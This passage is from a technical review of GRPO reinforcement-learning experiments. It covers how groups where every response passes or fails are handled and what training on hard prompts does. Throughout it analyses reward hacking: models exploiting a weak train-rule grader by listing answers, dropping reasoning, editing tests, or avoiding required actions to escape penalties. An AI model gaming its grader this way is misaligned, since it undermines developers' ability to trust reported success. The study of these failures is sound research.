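| 32 | 0.595 |

The ceiling did not rise steadily with group size, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers concluded that group size matters little at this batch size, though it might matter more with much larger batches.

Lian found a clearer benefit in going from very small groups to moderate ones. GRPO did better with four responses per prompt than with two, but only marginally better with eight than with four. Lian did not hold the total number of responses fixed, so the runs with larger groups also had more data.

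### Accuracy gains and hacking

The filtering comparisons here measure accuracy, mostly on maths, so they don't show whether filtering changes the share of passing responses that are hacks.

The type of grader also limits what these experiments could have found. Most of the runs checked a final answer against an answer key, and such graders rarely accept a wrong answer. DAPO made checking even easier by rewriting its problems so that every answer was a whole number. A model can sometimes guess the right number, but it has few other ways to exploit the grader.

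Lian describes reward hacking in GRPO runs with a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. Responses became shorter, and some earned a reward for an answer with no reasoning. Lian attributes this to the way GRPO averages over a response's length, and found that a larger reward for proper formatting helped. The observation comes from varying the penalty, so it is not evidence about the effects of filtering. The case is also mild, because a correct equation solves a Countdown puzzle whether or not the model shows its reasoning.

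DAPO reports that the final reward on training problems often correlated little with accuracy on validation problems, and attributes this to overfitting. A model that had learned to exploit the training grader could produce the same gap, and only checking the passing responses would distinguish the two explanations.

Such a check would be most useful on runs that retire easy prompts, since those runs shift training towards hard ones. ScaleRL includes retirement, and the researchers also trained with it on a mix of maths and coding problems. They graded the code with unit tests, which are easier to exploit than an answer key, and they also used pass rate to measure progress on held-out coding problems. A trick that exploited the tests in both training and evaluation would therefore have counted as an improvement.

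## Controlled experiments: learning from groups in which every response passes

Several methods give all-pass groups a learning signal instead of filtering them out as uninformative. They either reward each passing response relative to a standard outside the group or rank the passing responses against each other. Most of these methods also give all-fail groups a signal, so a better final score doesn't show that the all-pass groups helped.

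### The same reward for every pass

The simplest approach replaces the group's average with a fixed number. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, tested the *sign advantage*:

advantage = 2 × reward − 1

A pass gets +1 and a failure gets −1, whatever happened in the rest of the group, so eight passing responses get +1 each.

The main experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on GSM8K's school maths problems. The untrained model scored 25.5%. The baseline is called Dr. GRPO, but it divides by the group's standard deviation, so the table lists it as GRPO.

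| Responses per prompt | GRPO | Sign advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

All-pass groups can account for little of the 45-point gap in the first row. In a logged GRPO run with groups of four, 55% of groups were all-fail and only 14.5% were all-pass.

The untrained model's score also understates its ability. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, with a 512-token response limit, it answered 81.4% correctly. Training had capped responses at 256 tokens, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within that limit and in the expected format. In the 512-token test, GRPO reached 85.3% and the sign advantage reached 93.2%.

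Doubling the group size helped GRPO more than the sign advantage did. With groups of eight, the sign advantage led GRPO by only 4.1 points on GSM8K and fell behind it on the harder MATH-500, scoring 29.3% against 32.3%. Nie and colleagues did not compare the sign advantage with filtering.

On average, the sign advantage pushes the model in the same direction as Dr. GRPO without the division. Let sᵢ again be the change that raises the probability of response i fastest. sᵢ averages to zero over the model's own responses, because making one response more likely makes others less likely. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward therefore doesn't change the average update. The sign advantage gives twice the gradient of the pass rate, and subtracting the group mean gives (G − 1)/G times the same gradient. Signals from all-pass groups change the size and noise of the update, but they would not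 by themselves counter a drift towards hard prompts.

Nie and colleagues argue that learning from silent groups matters more than the size of the average update. Their evidence is a weaker version that gives responses in silent groups only +1/G or −1/G. It reached 45.9% with groups of four, although by their calculation its average update is smaller than GRPO's at a pass rate of 0.25. Small batches may explain this result. The logged run had four groups per update, and 69% of groups were silent. If silent groups were spread randomly across updates, about 23% of GRPO's updates had no reward signal, which would almost never happen with large batches.

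### Weighting each token by the model's uncertainty

A fixed advantage can also apply to silent groups alone. *CAST* (2026) describes a variant called Strict RLSD that does this and keeps GRPO's advantages in mixed groups. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, proposed a more selective version called RL-ZVP, short for reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts. In an all-pass group, it sets

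advantage of token t = α × Hₜ

Hₜ is the token's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about what to write at that point, and α is usually 0.1. In a group where every response fails, the advantage is −α × (the highest entropy in the response − Hₜ), so the tokens the model was most uncertain about are penalized least.

Eight passing responses all receive a positive signal, concentrated on tokens where the model had likely alternatives. If the model gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 and the chosen token gets +0.069. A token with probability 1 gets 0. The signal therefore fades as the model puts more probability on a single solution.

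The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. The dynamic sampling runs made as many updates as the others but needed more responses. With the smaller model they needed 2.5 times as many as GRPO, and with the larger one 5.3 times as many.

| Model and training problems | GRPO | Dynamic sampling | RL-ZVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, MATH | 31.1% | 32.9% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO's problems | 49.9% | 49.6% | 55.1% |

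RL-ZVP's largest gain over GRPO on a single benchmark was 8.61 points, on OlympiadBench with the larger model. When Le and colleagues compared the methods on a similar number of responses, RL-ZVP beat dynamic sampling by 20 points with the larger model. But dynamic sampling made only 32 updates in that run, against 1,056 for RL-ZVP, because the model initially solved about 2% of the problems, so nearly every group had to be replaced.

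Their ablation on the smaller model is the most direct attempt to separate the two kinds of group that give no learning signal. It reports accuracy averaged over three of the benchmarks.

| Silent groups that get a signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 46.79% |
| All-fail only | 47.25% |
| All-pass only | 47.75% |
| Both | 49.90% |
| Both, with +1 and −1 in place of the entropy weights | 46.88% |

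Learning from all-pass groups added 0.96 points on its own and 2.65 points when all-fail groups already had a signal. This evidence is thin because most of the gain came from AMC23, which has only 40 questions, and because the scores are each run's best results on these same benchmarks. The choice of α also mattered a lot, since RL-ZVP did no better than GRPO at 0.05 or 0.3.

The last row is another reason to doubt the large GSM8K result. Giving +1 or −1 to groups with no learning signal gained almost nothing here, where each update covered 32 prompts instead of four.

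The larger model had no such ablation. It solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch at the start, so its 8.61-point gain may come more from all-fail groups. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) also finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail groups and performance. That doesn't show that these groups lowered performance, because a weaker model will fail more prompts anyway. *EP-GRPO* claims that its signal for silent groups is critical late in training, but its ablation compares final scores, which can't show when the signal helped.

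The benefit was smaller in an independent comparison. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about images. RL-ZVP averaged 61.9% across eight benchmarks, compared with 60.3% for GRPO and 61.0% for DAPO.

### Comparing the model with its starting point

AAPO, the method of Xiong and colleagues in the paper of that name, pairs each response with one from a frozen copy of the starting model:

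advantage = GRPO's advantage + (reward − reward of the paired response)

A clipping rule keeps the second term, the *advantage margin*, between −0.2 and +0.28. Under pass/fail grading, each of eight passing responses gets +0.28 if its partner failed and 0 if its partner passed. If the starting model passes the prompt a quarter of the time, about six of the eight get +0.28. If it always passes, all eight get 0 and the group still gives no learning signal. The margin thus keeps rewarding what the model has learned during training.

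An all-fail group gets a signal only where the starting model passed, so problems that neither model can solve give no signal. A larger share of AAPO's extra signal than of RL-ZVP's should therefore come from all-pass groups. But the margin also applies in mixed groups, and no ablation isolates its effect on all-pass groups.

AAPO changes both GRPO's loss function and its advantages, so the fairest comparison is with GPG, which has a similar loss but no margin. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

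| Model | GRPO | GPG | AAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 14.2% | 16.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 55.2% | 55.6% | 56.7% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Not given | 47.5% | 52.4% |

Periodically replacing the frozen copy with the current model lowered the Qwen scores by 1.3 and 1.4 points. This is consistent with the margin helping, since a more recent copy passes more often and leaves a smaller margin. Sampling the extra responses made each step take 28% to 46% longer. The comparisons do not include dynamic sampling or zero-variance filtering.

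### Ranking correct solutions

Eight responses can reach the same right answer by better and worse reasoning. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou and colleagues use a second language model as a judge to tell them apart. Mixed groups keep the ordinary pass/fail reward. A silent group goes through a tournament:

1. The judge reads two responses along with the problem and the correct answer, and picks the better one or declares a tie.
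2. In the full version, it compares all 28 pairs in a group of eight, and each response's reward is its share of wins.
3. In the cheaper "live" version, each new response meets only the best, middle and worst of those already finished, for at most 18 comparisons.
4. The live version then estimates a strength β for each response with the Bradley–Terry model, in which response i beats response j with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)). It rescales the strengths to run from 0 to 1 and uses them as rewards.
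5. GRPO's formula turns the rewards into advantages.

If the full tournament produces a clear ranking of eight correct responses, their advantages are +1.53, +1.09, +0.65, +0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53. Training then makes the four lowest-ranked responses less likely, and the last one gets a larger penalty than a wrong answer in an evenly split group, which gets −1. The advantages would be the same even if the differences between the responses were trivial.

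Training the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model this way gave these averages over six maths, science and coding benchmarks:

| Treatment of silent groups | Average score |
|---|---|
| Discard and replace | 46.3% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 51.3% |
| Full tournament | 53.5% |
| Live tournament | 53.9% |

The baseline generated 908 responses per update to fill a batch of 480, so this is effectively a comparison with dynamic sampling. The live tournament needed 455 responses and shortened each step by 27%, but running the judge took additional compute. About two-thirds of the 7.6-point gain came from having a judge at all. The main judge had 685 billion parameters, so the smaller model may simply have benefited from a much stronger model's evaluations of its responses.

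The experiments do not separate all-pass from all-fail groups. The lead over the baseline grew late in training, when all-pass groups were more common, but accumulated gains from earlier training could also explain this growth.

In one all-pass example, two responses correctly answered a question about a function's possible domains, and the judge preferred the one that explained why no other points could be included. That preference is sensible, and the grader could not have provided it because it gave both responses full reward. The judge's preference in an all-fail example is less reassuring. It preferred an answer of 20 to one of 41 partly because 20 was closer to the correct answer, 27, even though the 20 came from a false pattern.

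### Rewarding and penalizing the path

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, split training into two stages, which helps show where the gains come from. Stage 1 deals with problems the model usually fails. It breaks them into smaller questions with checkable answers, so the model can earn credit for partial progress. Stage 2 returns to the original problems. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets

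reward = useful share × Φ × κ

A judge model labels every step of the solution, and the useful share is the proportion of steps that advance it. Φ lowers the reward for mechanical, redundant, backtracking and mistaken steps. κ = 1 / (1 + a ln(N + 1)) lowers it slightly as the number of steps N grows, and the parameter a controls how strongly. Eight correct solutions will rarely tie on this scale, so GRPO favours the better-scoring ones and penalizes the others. Groups of eight wrong solutions still tie at 0, so they don't contribute to any gain from Stage 2.

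| Training problems | GRPO | After Stage 1 | After Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO's problems | 55.8% | 65.9% | 66.4% |
| Big-Math | 53.6% | 62.4% | 64.8% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from Stage 1, and therefore from hard problems. Stage 2 added 0.5 and 2.4 points, part of which may have come from mixed groups, and shortened responses by 16% and 4% respectively. With 128 attempts per problem, the model solved slightly fewer problems after Stage 2 than before on two of three small tests, so its responses may have become less varied.

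In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) train models that act in several steps, such as running commands on a computer. A fixed set of rules penalizes each bad action and credits each required one. If eight attempts all succeed but two break a rule, the outcome reward provides no learning signal, but the penalties still train the model to avoid those two actions.

On system-administration and customer-service tasks, models trained only on the outcome learned to succeed but broke rules in nearly every attempt. Adding the path signals to training brought violations close to zero while success stayed high. All-pass groups should matter most in this setting, although the experiments did not isolate them.

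On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt with the penalties. The model succeeded only about 10% of the time with or without them, so most of the learning signal must have come from groups that included failures. The faster learning that Li and Shi report from rewarding partial progress also comes from groups in which every response fails.

### What each method would do to a hack

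None of these experiments counted hacks that passed the grader, so the evidence about them comes from the formulas. Suppose all eight responses pass, six honestly and two by hacking.

| Method | Advantages of the six honest responses | Advantages of the two hacks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO or filtering | 0 | 0 |
| Sign advantage | +1 | +1 |
| RL-ZVP | 0.1 × entropy of each token | 0.1 × entropy of each token |
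| AAPO | +0.28 or 0 | +0.28 or 0 |
| Tournament, judge ranks hacks last | +1.53 down to −0.65 | −1.09 and −1.53 |
| Tournament, judge ranks hacks first | +0.65 down to −1.53 | +1.53 and +1.09 |

Rewarding every pass lets the model learn from groups in which every response passes, which would otherwise leave the probability of hacks unchanged. As long as the model still fails the prompt occasionally, this reward makes hacks more likely and failures less likely, but it does not favour hacks over honest solutions. If the model can no longer fail, the updates from the sign advantage cancel out on average. Chance differences between groups can still accumulate until either hacks or honest solutions crowd out the other.

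AAPO's bonus is largest on prompts that the starting model failed and the trained model now passes every time. These include prompts that the trained model passes by using a newly learned exploit. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the margin reduces the risk of reward hacking, but a hack that passes gets the same bonus as a legitimate solution.

Once every response passes, only a tie-breaker can discourage a hack. *RLVP* gives editing the test files as an example of an action to penalize, and a rule can detect such edits reliably. But a hack that the rules or the judge miss will benefit, because lowering the other responses' scores raises its score relative to theirs.

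The model can also learn to satisfy the tie-breaker at the expense of the task. When Liu and colleagues removed the useful share from their Stage 2 reward, responses shrank to 4,281 tokens and accuracy fell to 58.8%, from 65.9% before Stage 2. Accuracy also fell when they removed either of the other terms, replaced the step labels with one overall score, or used a simple length penalty. Wrong answers still received a reward of 0 in the versions that altered the reward's terms, so rewarding only correct answers did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

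Li and Shi found a similar problem when they trained a customer-service model with general rules, such as confirming before making certain calls. The model soon learned to avoid violations by not making the calls. A penalty with no reward for success made a theorem-proving model stop succeeding in all three runs. All-pass groups offer some protection against this total failure, because a model that stops attempting the task starts to fail and the grader's signal returns.

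Li and Shi also tried using the model as its own judge. It identified failed attempts afterwards better than their written rules did, but training on its judgements left the reward at zero. Training on the outcome raised the reward from 0.09 to 0.50. They conclude that a learned judge only moves the hacking problem into the judge. The result shows that this judge was a poor reward, but is weaker evidence that the model exploited it. In another experiment, they traced the failure to the judge's false alarms. A separate, much larger judge like the one in *Reasoning Arena* might work better.

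### Whether models forget what they have mastered

Dropping all-pass groups avoids rewarding hacks or creating a new target to exploit, but the model gets no practice on those prompts while updates from other prompts keep changing it. To test whether the model forgets them, Qin and colleagues brought back some "mastered" prompts, meaning those for which every sampled response had passed, later in the run. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews (21%), some responses passed and others failed.

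That figure overstates forgetting, because a model can produce an all-pass group without having mastered the question. At a steady pass rate of 0.97, the next group of eight still has a 22% chance of containing a failure. The same problem affects their count of validation questions that the model once answered correctly and now gets wrong. That count rises through training, but it can include questions that the model got right only by luck.

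In a more convincing, controlled comparison, Qin and colleagues started from the same checkpoint and reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below the level seen with immediate review. Some of the gap may reflect extra practice on the prompts reviewed earlier, but the comparison shows that leaving mastered prompts alone reduces retention.

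Their remedy, ReMind, keeps a queue of mastered prompts and uses them to fill a tenth of the batch every fifth step, so they make up about 2% of all training prompts. It samples new responses each time. A prompt leaves the queue if all its new responses pass and goes back in if any fail. The table gives averages over the eight image benchmarks.

| Method | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
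| GRPO | 60.3% | 64.1% |
| DAPO | 61.0% | 64.5% |

This beat RL-ZVP's 61.9% without rewarding all-pass groups. The gain is surprisingly large because, if 21% of reviews produce a mixed group, only about 0.4% of the training prompts were reviews that provided any learning signal. Reviewing more often did not improve the result further.

To prevent forgetting directly, *MCPO* (2026) penalises large changes in the model's behaviour on mastered prompts from one update to the next. It also gives more weight to prompts that the model mostly passes. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, it scored 61.3%, one point above GRPO.

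These results don't show that permanently retiring easy prompts does lasting harm. Retirement raised the fitted ceiling in the initial ScaleRL tests, and practice on harder problems may keep the easier skills in use. ReMind ran alongside methods that leave every prompt in the pool, so its tests measured the benefit of reviewing a prompt sooner, not the harm of never seeing it again.

Reviewing prompts and holding behaviour steady can both preserve a hack as easily as a legitimate skill. MCPO's penalty applies to any prompt that the model passes every time, even if it passes by exploiting the grader. ReMind grades its reviews with the original grader, so a review can reteach a hack that the model has begun to forget.

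## Controlled experiments: what models learn from hard prompts

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares models trained on problems of different difficulty, drawn from the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The researchers sampled eight responses to each problem from the model before training and sorted the problems by how many responses passed. They then ran GRPO separately on each subset, with groups of eight and the same total number of responses in every run. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

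| Model | Untrained | Trained on problems it solved 8 times out of 8 | On problems it solved at least once | On problems it never solved | On all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9% | 33.6% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1% | 43.0% | 47.6% | 35.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.3% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 19.7% | 20.8% |

Training on only the easy and medium problems, those the model solved at least once, gave better results than training on the full set. The researchers conclude that very hard problems dilute the learning signal. But the lead is less than a point in each row, and for the smallest model it comes entirely from AIME 2024, where the model solved one more problem out of 30. On the other four benchmarks, the full set did slightly better. The safer conclusion is that leaving out the hardest problems did not hurt performance.

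Training on only the hardest problems gave a much clearer result. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 12 points lower than it did after training on easy and medium problems, and slightly lower than it did before training. The simplest explanation is a lack of signal. Even a problem with a pass rate of 0.05 gives a group of eight with both correct and incorrect responses only about a third of the time, and many problems in this subset must have had lower pass rates than that.

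A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers reversed the hard problems by hiding one of the numbers in the question, supplying the answer and asking for the missing number. The smallest model averaged 36.9% after training on the reversed problems, about the same as after training on the full set. The researchers compare this with 30.9% for the original hard problems, but those scores match the untrained model's on every benchmark, so they may be a copying error. The table gives 31.9% for the original hard problems, which is still five points lower than the result for the reversed ones. Each problem could yield several rewritten versions, so some of the gain may come from having more questions.

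### Training on a single problem

The researchers also trained the smallest model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each class. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, where the untrained model scored 64.0%.

| Training problem | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.0% | 66.3% | 68.6% |
| Medium | 64.6% | 67.3% | 72.0% |
| Hard | 48.0% | 63.5% | 71.4% |

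Three of the ten hard problems never produced a pass, and training on them barely changed the score. Of the other seven, four raised it and three lowered it. The problem that raised it the most had a pass rate of 0.43 at the start of its run. At that rate, eight attempts in a row would all fail only about 1% of the time, so the problem probably wasn't hard. Without it, the remaining six are evenly split between helpful and harmful.

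The training reward ended at 0.98 or higher in all seven runs, so a developer watching only the reward could not have distinguished the run that ended at 71.4% from the one that ended at 48.0%.

The paper traces one harmful run. The problem asks for an angle in a figure with two parallel lines, a right angle and an angle marked 130°. The model wrote only the final answer, 40, which is correct, and the grader gave it full reward. Over 58 steps of training on this problem, the average response on the benchmarks shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before accuracy fell, so the researchers suggest monitoring response length as an early warning.

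They describe this collapse as consistent with reward hacking, but three different things can earn an undeserved pass on a hard problem:

- **A guess** gives the right answer with no work behind it. The answer key is correct, and the same guess would fail on most other problems.
- **Flawed reasoning** is a real attempt at the task that reaches the right answer despite a mistake. Some of its steps may be worth learning.
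- **An exploit** passes because of something the grader fails to check. It can work on every prompt with the same fault, whatever the right answer is.

The response that gives only 40 is closest to a guess, though the model could have worked out 130 − 90 = 40 without writing anything down. It counts as reward hacking only if the task was to derive the answer and not just to state it. It would not count under Moya and colleagues' definition, which covers only wrong responses.

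Training on one problem also makes a guess far more rewarding than usual, because every group uses the same prompt and answering 40 always passes. In ordinary training, answering immediately would fail on many other prompts, and groups with both passing and failing responses would discourage the habit. The run therefore shows how much damage one undeserved pass can do when nothing corrects it, but not how often this happens with a varied set of prompts.

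The paper gives six more examples of harmful hard problems. In five of them, the response shown disagrees with the answer key, so it would have earned no reward. These five help explain why the problems are hard, but they don't show what training reinforced. One of the five is a faulty prompt that asks for the total cost of someone's pills over 14 days. The correct answer is $574, but the key gives $41, the cost for one day, so the model's correct response fails and a response that didn't multiply by 14 would pass.

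The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that training made more active on words associated with reasoning. Training on hard problems strengthened 35 such features that no other subset strengthened, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones. But it also weakened more existing features than training on any other subset, and some of the features it strengthened responded to surface details, such as the letters that label points in geometry. This fits the erratic scores, although a method based on particular words may partly measure writing style.

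### Credit for lucky guesses

Wang and colleagues, who split passes into reasoned answers and lucky guesses, do not label individual responses as guesses. They infer the share of guesses from the form of the answer. Let r be the chance that the model reasons its way to the answer, and g the chance that a guess is right. The pass rate is then

p = r + (1 − r) × g

The second term is the part due to guessing, and dividing it by p gives the share of passes that are guesses. For whole-number answers between −10 and 10, where g is about 4.8%, this gives:

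| Chance of reasoning to the answer (r) | Share of passes that are guesses |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.02 | 70% |

GRPO adds to this by giving rare passes extra weight. A lone pass in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87. On a four-option question, a lone pass is especially poor evidence of skill, because guessing alone would produce four passes on average. Undeserved credit per response is therefore largest in groups with very few passes.

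Wang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the problem is greatest on easy problems. Guessable answers, such as short numbers, make up 69.2% of the easiest level of MATH and 45.9% of the hardest. But this difference is small compared with the rise from 1% to 70% in the table, so guesses should still receive a larger share of the credit on hard problems. The table assumes that a model picks an answer at random whenever it fails to reason to the right one. In practice, it will often write a mistaken solution, whose answer may be right more or less often than a random pick.

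Another number in the paper overstates how well guessing works. Always answering "2" would score 2.69% on the MATH training problems, but Wang and colleagues report a score of 20.6% for picking at random from the ten most common answers. That can't be right, because picking at random among answers can't score higher than always giving the best one. The 20.6% is presumably the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten.

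Their correction, which gives every pass the same advantage, raised the small model's average on eight benchmarks. Almost all of the gain came from tests with few possible answers:

| Benchmarks | GRPO | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Four with free-form answers | 30.0% | 30.1% |
| Four with a small set of possible answers | 38.5% | 43.1% |

This pattern seems to support the theory, since guessing succeeds most often on multiple-choice tests. Wang and colleagues show two test questions on which the GRPO-trained model worked out the right answer but chose the wrong letter. They suggest that it had learned a shortcut for choosing letters. But the model trained on MATH, whose answers are almost never letters, so training could rarely have rewarded a lucky guess at a letter. The correction may have helped for another reason, such as preserving the starting model's ability to follow the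 multiple-choice format.

The multiple-choice scores were also noisy. Over the last 30 checkpoints of the GRPO run, their standard deviation was about 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 for free-form answers. The paper reports each method's best checkpoint, but the correction stayed ahead of GRPO for most of training on three of these tests, so one lucky checkpoint doesn't explain the whole gain. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the correction raised the average on a harder set of benchmarks by only one point, from 42.8% to 43.8%.

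### Rare passes and unstable training

When a model occasionally passes a hard prompt, there are dangers besides guesses and exploits. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of maths problems. The model initially solved the easy ones 30% to 60% of the time and the hard ones at most once in 16 attempts.

Training on the easy set worked best with both a KL penalty and an entropy term, which stopped the model from settling too early on one kind of answer. The same terms made training unstable on the hard set. Cheng and colleagues explain that an entropy term can make responses longer and more random while the optimiser strongly reinforces the rare responses that pass. A KL penalty can delay this but doesn't always prevent it.

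They also tried excluding zero-variance groups, where every response gets the same reward, from the KL and entropy terms. This reduced the instability, but removing the two terms altogether gave steadier training and a higher reward. The instability that remained after filtering must have come from mixed groups, which on this set usually contain very few passes.

That doesn't prove that the large advantage of a rare pass was the cause, because the experiment did not vary it. The reward signal may instead have been too weak relative to the KL and entropy terms. In a group with one pass out of 16, GRPO's multiplier on the update is 0.24, about half its value in an evenly split group. The KL and entropy terms keep their full strength, so their weight relative to reward roughly doubles. Either way, zero-variance filtering does not make it safe to train on a hard set with the settings that suit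 an easy one.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how training on hard problems affects performance on easier ones. They trained the model on problems it had failed 128 times in a row, either alone or mixed with easier problems. Training on the hard problems alone caused severe forgetting on the easier ones. Replacing half of the hard problems with moderately difficult ones largely prevented this and only slightly reduced performance on the hard problems. Adding problems the model already solved 60% to 90% of the time brought no further benefit and sometimes made results worse.

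Progress was uneven even on the easy set. Some problems that the model had solved 30% to 60% of the time ended up with pass rates near zero, because learning to solve one problem can interfere with solving another. A model can therefore improve on average while some prompts that used to produce mixed groups start producing all-fail groups. Larger groups reduced this interference.

### Evidence that hard prompts teach useful skills

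Training on hard problems looks better when the measure is how many problems a model can solve at all. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH and discarded the problems it still never solved. They sorted the rest by the trained model's accuracy and trained new copies of the starting model on different subsets. Their main measure was pass@128, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts.

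| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

After 512 steps, training on the full set or on easy problems had reduced the range of problems the model could solve, while training on hard problems had roughly preserved it. The difference was clearer on test problems the starting model had never solved, where pass@128 rose steadily with training on hard problems but not with training on the full set. This is evidence against the view that hard prompts mostly teach shortcuts.

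However, accuracy on the hard training problems barely improved. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the run to 2,048 steps, the model solved more problems that it previously couldn't, but overall pass@128 fell because it failed on easier problems it had solved before. A repeat with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave weaker support. Training on hard problems beat training on the full set on all three tests, but the resulting model scored below the starting model on two of them. Each setting had only one run.

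Pass@128 is also unusually sensitive to guessing. A model with a 0.5% chance of guessing an answer correctly will do so at least once in 128 attempts about 47% of the time. Training that makes answers more varied could therefore raise pass@128 without teaching the model to solve anything new. To rule this out, someone would have to read the successful solutions.

Differences in method could explain why these results differ from the poor scores from hard problems in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*. Nguyen and colleagues left out problems that stayed unsolved after training, which would have removed many impossible problems and faulty answer keys. They also counted a problem as solved after one success in 128 attempts, whereas the other experiment measured accuracy on a single attempt. A model can improve on the first measure while getting worse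 on the second. Cheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off on their hardest problems, where larger groups raised the chance of at least one correct answer but lowered average accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the gradient, which determines how far each update moves the model, and found it larger on the easier subsets. They argue that easy problems therefore dominate training on a mixed set. They count a problem as easy if the model solved it often *after* training, so many of these problems may have started at middling pass rates, where mixed groups are common and the multiplier is largest. The result therefore need not contradict the claim that training pressure moves to hard prompts. It is good evidence that the hardest prompts don't dominate from the start, but it doesn't show what happens once the model has mastered the others.

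### Changing only the grader

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* reports an experiment that used a deliberately exploitable grader, unlike these experiments on difficulty. Each task describes a set of trains and their cars and states which trains travel east. The model has to find a rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train travels east if it has a red car".

The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO with different graders:

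1. The weak grader checked whether the response gave the right direction for each train in the task. A list of the eastbound trains passed just as a rule did.
2. The strict grader first renamed every train and car but kept their colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still worked, but a list of the old names failed.

All other settings were the same. During both runs, the researchers scored the responses with both graders. The gap between the two scores measured how much reward came from lists instead of rules. The maximum reward was 10.

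When training used the weak grader, the two graders' scores rose together until about step 250. The weak grader's score then kept rising while the strict grader's levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. When training used the strict grader, the gap stayed near zero throughout. Since only the training grader differed, this is strong evidence that the weak grader caused the exploit to spread, although there was only one run of each kind.

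The result extends Moya and colleagues' hint-copying experiment, in which the model had learned the exploit from demonstrations before GRPO began. Here the exploit was rare at first and spread during training. In Zhang's coding experiment, by contrast, incomplete tests let some incorrect programs earn reward, but the share of such programs did not grow. One likely reason is that listing the trains is one simple method that works on every task, while an incorrect program that passes a weak test usually depends on the details of that test.

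The strict score levelled off rather than falling, which suggests that lists mostly earned reward on tasks the model had been failing and replaced few honest solutions. This would fit the claim that exploits spread where honest passes are rare. But the paper doesn't break down the gap by difficulty during training, and the late start might only mean that the model took 250 steps to find the exploit. The rise in shortcuts on harder tasks was measured in finished models.

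### Filtering and exploitable graders together

An experiment would have to vary both the filter and the grader to test whether filtering makes hacking worse, and none described so far does. A few comparisons of GRPO with DAPO come closer, because standard DAPO includes dynamic sampling.

*ProRetrieval* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write search programs for product and email databases. On the product searches, GRPO and DAPO reached almost the same peak, with the right item ranked first for 80.9% and 80.8% of queries respectively. GRPO's performance then swung up and down, so the researchers had to pick a good checkpoint, while DAPO stayed stable. This counts against the idea that the DAPO recipe generally leads to worse behaviour late in training.

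It is weak evidence about filtering, though. You et al. credit DAPO's stability to its different limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability, and their description of the method doesn't mention dynamic sampling. Their reward also adds up separate scores for format, successful execution, the right result and length, so exact ties should be less common than under pass/fail grading, and a filter would remove fewer groups.

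In Wang and colleagues' experiment, DAPO scored 42.8% on the four benchmarks with few possible answers, close to the 43.1% for their correction. This suggests that dynamic sampling, if active, did not worsen results on guessable questions. But the paper describes the advantage formula as the only difference between the methods, so dynamic sampling may have been off.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found that DAPO did no better than GRPO. Its experiments did include bad rewards, but these came from wrong labels. A wrong label on a maths problem rewards one particular wrong answer, whereas an exploit such as listing the trains can carry over to other prompts.

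The train tasks would suit the missing experiment because they already have a weak grader, a strict grader and 20 levels of complexity. Researchers could use the weak grader to train separate models with plain GRPO, dynamic sampling and permanent removal of mastered tasks, then compare the gap between the weak and strict scores at each level. If dynamic sampling only enlarges the update, the gap should open in fewer steps but be about the same size once the models have made equal progress. Permanent removal should widen the gap, because the remaining tasks would be those where honest solutions are rarest.

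## Tests of finished models: hacking and grader faults by task difficulty

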